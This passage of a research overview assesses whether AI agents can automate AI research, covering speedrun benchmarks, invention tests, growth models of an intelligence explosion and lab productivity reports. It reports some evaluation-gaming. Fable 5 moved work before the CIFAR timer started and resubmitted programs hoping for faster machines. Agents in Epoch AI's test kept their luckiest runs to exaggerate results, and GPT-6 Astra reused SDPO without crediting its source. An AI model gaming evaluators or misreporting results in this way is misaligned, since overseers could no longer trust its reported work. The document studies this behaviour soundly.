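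Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as model size grew, but Cunningham and Shetty note that the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, adopted Muon. A deep idea can therefore be worth far more than the seconds it saves in the contest.

METR estimated the cost of these improvements by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model judge the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, a 1% speed-up cost about $200 early on, when most ideas came from published work, and about $2,500 from January 2025. The cost has since stayed roughly constant while the training time has halved. The contributors said their tools and intuition improved while the remaining ideas got harder to find. If so, reuse of earlier work was just enough to offset the shrinking supply of ideas. The estimates are rough and leave out the work of outside researchers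 whose papers inspired some of the records.

### Agents on the speedrun

By March 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but they did not look very different from a random sample of recent human records. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In July 2026 METR tested six models working without human help. Each had up to $10,000, five days and 32 GPUs, and started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. METR then reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a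 4% improvement.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models, and those ideas accounted for 50% to 60% of the models' speed-up. He liked GPT-5.5's new data loader, which the agent wrote after measuring where each training step lost time. He rejected a trick that stopped training part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target, because it was too closely fitted to this contest. He described most of the changes as fiddling with settings.

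The agents used their budget inefficiently, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But Opus 4.8 found gains of only 1.5% in total, so even a free harness would raise its horizon to at most about $3,750. The assumed cost of human work affects the horizon much more. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

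Karpathy's autoresearch experiment had a better result, with 20 of about 700 changes kept and an 11% speed-up. His *nanochat* code probably had more easy improvements left than a program already improved through 78 records. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent's changes included new constants for AdamW, a multiplier in the attention layers and a different random seed, though any gain from the seed is more likely luck than a real improvement. Karpathy had not found the changes by hand, and he considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking research.

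### Longer runs and newer models

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (Prime Intellect, August 2026) covers 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had eight GPUs and no internet access. They started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with random seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would achieve about once in a thousand tries.

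The table shows how much of the 690-step gap some of the models closed.

| Model | Gap closed after one day (%) | Gap closed by the end (%) | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.5 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

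Each newer model got further than its predecessor, even when both had run for the same time. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8% of the gap, and most differences between generations were larger than that. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising, so the results are somewhat better than a typical run would produce.

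Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Returns fell steeply, but the agent had not stopped. One reason it kept finding savings is that the improvements interacted, whereas the apple-picking model treats them as independent. The better agents retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the program, and one late retest saved 31 steps. They also removed accepted ideas that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes, it tried pairs that were harmful separately but useful together.

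The starting point also mattered a great deal. Opus 4.8 reduced the number of steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's test, but saved only 1.5% of the time in METR's test, which began at the human record. The measures differ, but the agents in Prime Intellect's test also had years of published ideas to rediscover. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ideas.

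A model can also reproduce answers it learned in training, and cutting off the internet, as Prime Intellect did, does not prevent this. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 proposed "known speedrun improvements" from later records. METR discarded those runs and moved the starting point to record 78, after which none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

### Fable 5 on the CIFAR speedrun

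The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single GPU. In a test of three models, each had five runs of 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 lowered it to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement.

Its main idea was to train first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, then the full 32 by 32. Training on smaller images reduces the compute for early steps by more than the few extra steps add. The technique was well known for larger images, but no public CIFAR record had used it. Both older models had considered it without trying it. In one run, Opus 4.8 dismissed it because it wrongly recalled that an existing solution already used it.

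When an agent runs out of real improvements, it can spend extra effort exploiting weaknesses in the evaluator. During the test, Fable 5's best program appeared to be 22% faster than the old record, but much of this gain came from exploiting the timer. The agent moved part of the work to before the timer started. In the same run, it declared its work finished with half its tokens left, and the harness told it to continue. It then added a 60-second pause before the timed part so that the GPU could cool down. In other runs, it resubmitted the same program many times, hoping to get a faster machine.

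### From tuning to invention

In the speedruns, agents improve a working program and get a score within minutes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. The standard to match was SDPO, a method people had published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model gets one number per attempt, such as 0 for a program that fails its tests. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and its new predictions become the training targets, so a failed program provides a correction at every token.

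Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method to improve on. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, a method neither model had seen. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded changes outside the task, and even the remaining gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Fable 5 had come first in Prime Intellect's test, so its success at tuning did not carry over to invention here.

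Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, exploiting the optimizer's curse. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully, which makes it less useful.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 didn't match it either, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so lacking the idea was not the only obstacle.

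SDPO is a single, successful invention. Most human research projects produce nothing as good, so a typical team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen short. Epoch AI did not test such a team.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was how to detect that the data given to a model such as TabPFN has changed in character. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and more money for GPUs.

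The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small datasets, often handpicked or artificial, and abandoned them after weak results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the flaws the authors later criticized, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

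The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the harness had held the agents back by repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They also point out that nobody knows how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research like this. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, the speedruns are the better guide.

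Agents sometimes have new ideas. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks from science and engineering, scores novelty separately from improvement. Some agents found novel approaches, but these were not robust enough to achieve large gains.

### Results since September 2026

The best result with a newer model came from the 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra. They produced a linear attention design that lowered perplexity by more than the last improvement by human designers had. The design is an invention of sorts, though the agents started from a strong human design.

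Other tests are less favorable. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November benchmark of 25 research challenges. Agents have 12 hours and H100 GPUs, and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An expenditure horizon estimated in July may already be out of date.

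### People and agents taking turns

All these experiments test agents working alone. In practice, people use agents as assistants, and a person with an agent may do better than either would alone. Human discoveries can also give agents more to do, which the apple-picking model leaves out. People invented Muon in 2024, and two years later the agents in Prime Intellect's test spent days finding better settings and additions for it. If every deep idea brings a new set of easy improvements, an agent that has stopped making progress can start again without a stronger model.

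For agents to keep progress going without people, each generation has to improve the next by more than its predecessor did. Cunningham and Shetty express this in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. Doubling one generation's time horizon would have to improve its research enough to more than double the next generation's. Whether this happens depends on how many more improvements agents can find each time their time horizon grows. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy improvements in the initial training of large models, where testing an idea is slow and expensive, and more in prompts and harnesses, where agents can test ideas cheaply.

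## From the record of automated search to AI-driven AI research

Speedruns and research tasks test one agent on one problem, but an AI company works on many problems at once and can use each new AI model to help build the next. Nobody can run that whole process as a controlled experiment, so forecasts rely either on analogy with earlier searches or on a model of how research results affect later research.

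### The argument for a plateau

The argument from analogy is short:

1. Automated searches have leveled off within a fixed setup.
2. AI-driven AI research is a search of the same kind.
3. Therefore, AI-driven AI research will level off too.

This is a reference-class argument, which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones.

The first premise holds up well for architecture searches, kernel tuners and research agents, which mostly made their largest gains early. But the qualifier "within a fixed setup" is important. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the chess program Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026 on unchanged hardware, an average of 50 a year. People made nearly all the improvements, and in 2020 they replaced the program's handwritten rules for judging a position with a small neural network. A search that only tuned the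 numbers in those rules could not have made that change.

The second premise has some support. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists neural architecture search and hyperparameter tuning among the weak forms of recursive improvement already in use. Like automated search, AI-driven research has a proposer, an evaluator and a limited budget.

The main objection is that less of the setup stays fixed in AI-driven research. Zoph and Le's controller could choose only from a list of parts that people had written. A language model can rewrite the training code, produce new data or design a different test, and a better model replaces it within months. Each newer model got further than its predecessor in Prime Intellect's speedruns, so progress may continue across the series even if one model plateaus.

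However, most of the improvement between models came from outside the search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, for a combined growth of about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and spending account for 55% of that growth and algorithms for 45%. People also did most of the work on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Weco's ignition test, the one direct test of how well an improved agent makes further improvements, was inconclusive.

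This reply explains the past, but it does not show what would happen if AI systems took over most of the human work. No earlier search produced a large share of the system that proposed its candidates, so the record has no close precedent. The conclusion also depends on the choice of reference class. Human research is itself a search for better algorithms, and it has kept finding them for decades, though with a growing number of researchers.

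Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to follow an S-shaped curve eventually, but they regard it as unknown when AI research would start to slow. The slowdown could come soon, or only after AI systems have far surpassed people. Narrowing that range requires estimates of how much improvements in AI speed up research and how quickly further progress gets harder.

### When research feeds on its own results

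Economists usually start from a growth equation. Let S be software efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, and let E be the research effort at a given time. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = E^{\lambda}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much more progress a larger effort makes at once. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β were 0, the same effort would produce the same percentage gain forever. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

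$$g = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

When people do the research, growth stays steady only if the numerator of this fraction grows as fast as the denominator. In that case, software efficiency doubles r = λ/β times for every doubling of research effort, where r is the returns to research effort.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises with S if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

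Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After each doubling, the hardware can run twice as many systems.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Long-run r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
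| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. In the last row, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times add up to eight months. Taken literally, that means infinite efficiency after eight months, so physical limits would have to end the acceleration before then.

In the first row, r is below 1, so progress slows, but it does not reach a plateau unless the search space has a ceiling. Early growth can still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year. Such a slowdown would look very different from the plateau of a tile-size search.

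### What happens if experiments need more chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose effort combines labor L and experiment compute K as

$$E = L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the weight of labor. If AI labor grows in proportion to S while K stays fixed, effort grows only as S^α. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(αλ−β), so acceleration requires

$$r > \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

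With α at one half, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If λ = 1 and r = 1.4, for example, each doubling of software efficiency would take 16% longer than the one before. Without a compute constraint, the same values of λ and r would make each doubling take 18% less time than the one before.

The true weight may be lower than one half. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which would put the threshold at 3. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

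The formula assumes that more labor always helps somewhat, even with the same chips. But if every idea needs a large experiment, additional AI researchers will eventually just wait for results, unless they can replace experiments with careful reasoning. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labor can substitute for computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor substituted readily in one version of their model, but not in the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

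Eth and Davidson offer another answer to the constraint, which is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If experiments can stay the same size, the effective supply of computing grows along with S, and the threshold falls back to 1. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing. But small experiments can mislead, as when new optimizers lost most of their advantage over AdamW on larger models.

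Training time is a separate constraint, because a new model may take months to train and can't help with research until it is finished. Burtsev calculates that even with unlimited research capacity, the effect of an improvement can't multiply faster than once per development cycle. If each cycle takes six months and feeds back 1.5 times the original gain, the effect grows at most 1.5-fold every six months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave the model with ten times as much effective compute.

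### How large r is

Most of Eth and Davidson's estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared improvements in efficiency with growth in the amount of research.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Testing whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

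Five of the six estimates are above 1, but only the last two are above 2, and those are the least relevant to current AI. The last is also very rough. It divides a median improvement of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the evidence is compatible with a slowdown.

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upward because the figures exclude improvements in prompts and harnesses and count only the cost of old abilities, not the value of new ones. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, which they halve to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This halving has the same effect as setting α to one half, so the lower range should be compared with a threshold of 1. Comparing it with a threshold of 2 would count the hardware constraint twice.

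*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above 0, but it does not rule out acceleration, which depends on r. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same four decades, so r was near 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. Chip progress did not accelerate without limit, because people did the research and their number did not double each time the number of transistors did.

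The estimates for AI have larger problems. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimated that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Many earlier calculations had used threefold. If effort grows at the same rate in both cases, using tenfold instead roughly doubles r, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. But Ho doubts that research effort produced all of this growth. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold annual growth would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

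Better data probably explains part of the difference. Companies now filter their training text, pay for specialized examples and use large models to write text for smaller ones. Calculations can exaggerate the efficiency gained from the last method because they usually leave out the computing that went into the larger model.

Another part may come from innovations that yield large gains only at scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Ho describes, compared an older design, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but this figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the total gain came from two changes, the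 Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from using a few discoveries with more and more computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case,

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers who found brilliant algorithms would still have to wait for more chips.

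The past may also be a poor guide here because researchers expected computing to grow, so they looked for algorithms that would benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of computing would look for different algorithms, and might find many. Ho thinks limited computing will probably prevent an explosive feedback loop, but still gives a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

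More analysis of the same records is unlikely to resolve these disputes, and Epoch AI has called for experiments. Researchers could repeat Gundlach's comparisons with larger models, or limit the computing available to some research teams and see how much their progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labor and computing. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest running the experiment with AI agents as the labor, and surveying managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

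### How much better AI would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues used their own model, published in 2026, to estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration requires

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing and index scores. It means that a tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points.

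They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. To meet the condition, the seven points that a year's software progress adds would then have to triple research effort without any growth in staff or chips. That is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

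The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI tools to engineers was close to zero or unclear. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey estimate is very likely too high.

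This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. But a fourfold increase in staff productivity is not a fourfold increase in research effort. If labor has a weight of one third, effort rises only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point, which is below both thresholds. Whether the reported gain clears the threshold therefore depends on the rate of progress and the weight of labor, both of which the companies know much better than outsiders do.

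The feedback is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to have risen recently, since early language models were little help to researchers. But AI may help mainly with the parts of the work that are easy to score. By Amdahl's law, if training has two equally costly stages and AI improves only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and Shetty's agents, which make the easy improvements and then stop, would produce this kind of temporary spurt.

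In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the calculation as a loose first draft. They say an acceleration could fade because of shortages of data, computing and experiments, but they find none of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In forecasts from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave an 8% chance.

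### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most figures. Besides the fourfold estimate from its staff survey, it reported that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are easy to produce in quantity, so productivity must have risen by less. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

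Surveys of this kind have a poor record. In METR's trial from the first half of 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR began a new trial that August with more programmers and newer tools, but METR (2026) reports that the new trial's data are unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. Their refusal also suggests that the tools had improved. In a later METR survey of technical workers, self-reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, well below Anthropic's.

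OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure does not measure how much the company gained from using AI. In a more concrete example, GPT-5.6 Sol started and supervised the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that a larger one only has to check them. The resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient, according to an OpenAI statement that METR quotes. One model did help train another, but this made an existing model cheaper to run, and OpenAI's statement does not show that the next improvement became easier.

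The most direct measure of overall pace comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

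The two statements are compatible. If improvements get harder to find, a lab may need AI to contribute more and more just to keep its index rising steadily. AI's contribution may also have increased between October and November, when the company released several models in quick succession. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for that contribution, so the index remains the better evidence on pace.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

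For a METR study published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. This check does not depend on the companies' own accounts.

The change was sharpest in software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. In the browser Firefox, they rose from 210 to 342. The number of exploited vulnerabilities grew much less, so some of the new finds were probably minor, though attackers can also take months to exploit a vulnerability. METR judged an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. The wave of proofs that autumn has since removed most of the doubt.

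METR found no clear acceleration in seven long series of algorithmic improvements, including those for the chess engine Stockfish, the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns, data compression, and the matrix multiplication exponent. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimization problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. AI systems had contributed records to both speedruns without visibly changing their long-term pace.

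For the matrix multiplication exponent, one of the seven series, the flat record in August was a poor guide to what happened two months later. The six improvements between 2010 and 2024 had lowered the exponent by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October proof lowered it by about 50 times as much, and its November proof showed that no further improvement is possible.

METR considers several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, or language models may be better suited to that work. Companies may also keep improvements to AI training secret. Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing leading language models, so outsiders may see slower progress than the company does.

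Secrecy could also weaken the feedback itself. Burtsev shows that companies can amplify progress together even if none could do so alone. Suppose each of two equal companies gets back 0.7 of every gain through its own research and 0.4 through the other's. Their combined multiple is 1.1, which is above the threshold for amplification. If they stop sharing, each falls back to 0.7, which is below it.

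Even secret improvements should eventually show up in the models that companies release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. People developed this approach, and a new method can speed up progress for a while without making the next method easier to find. Burtsev argues more generally that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Distinguishing the two would require measuring, over several generations of models, how much each generation contributes to research on the next and how much harder that research has become.
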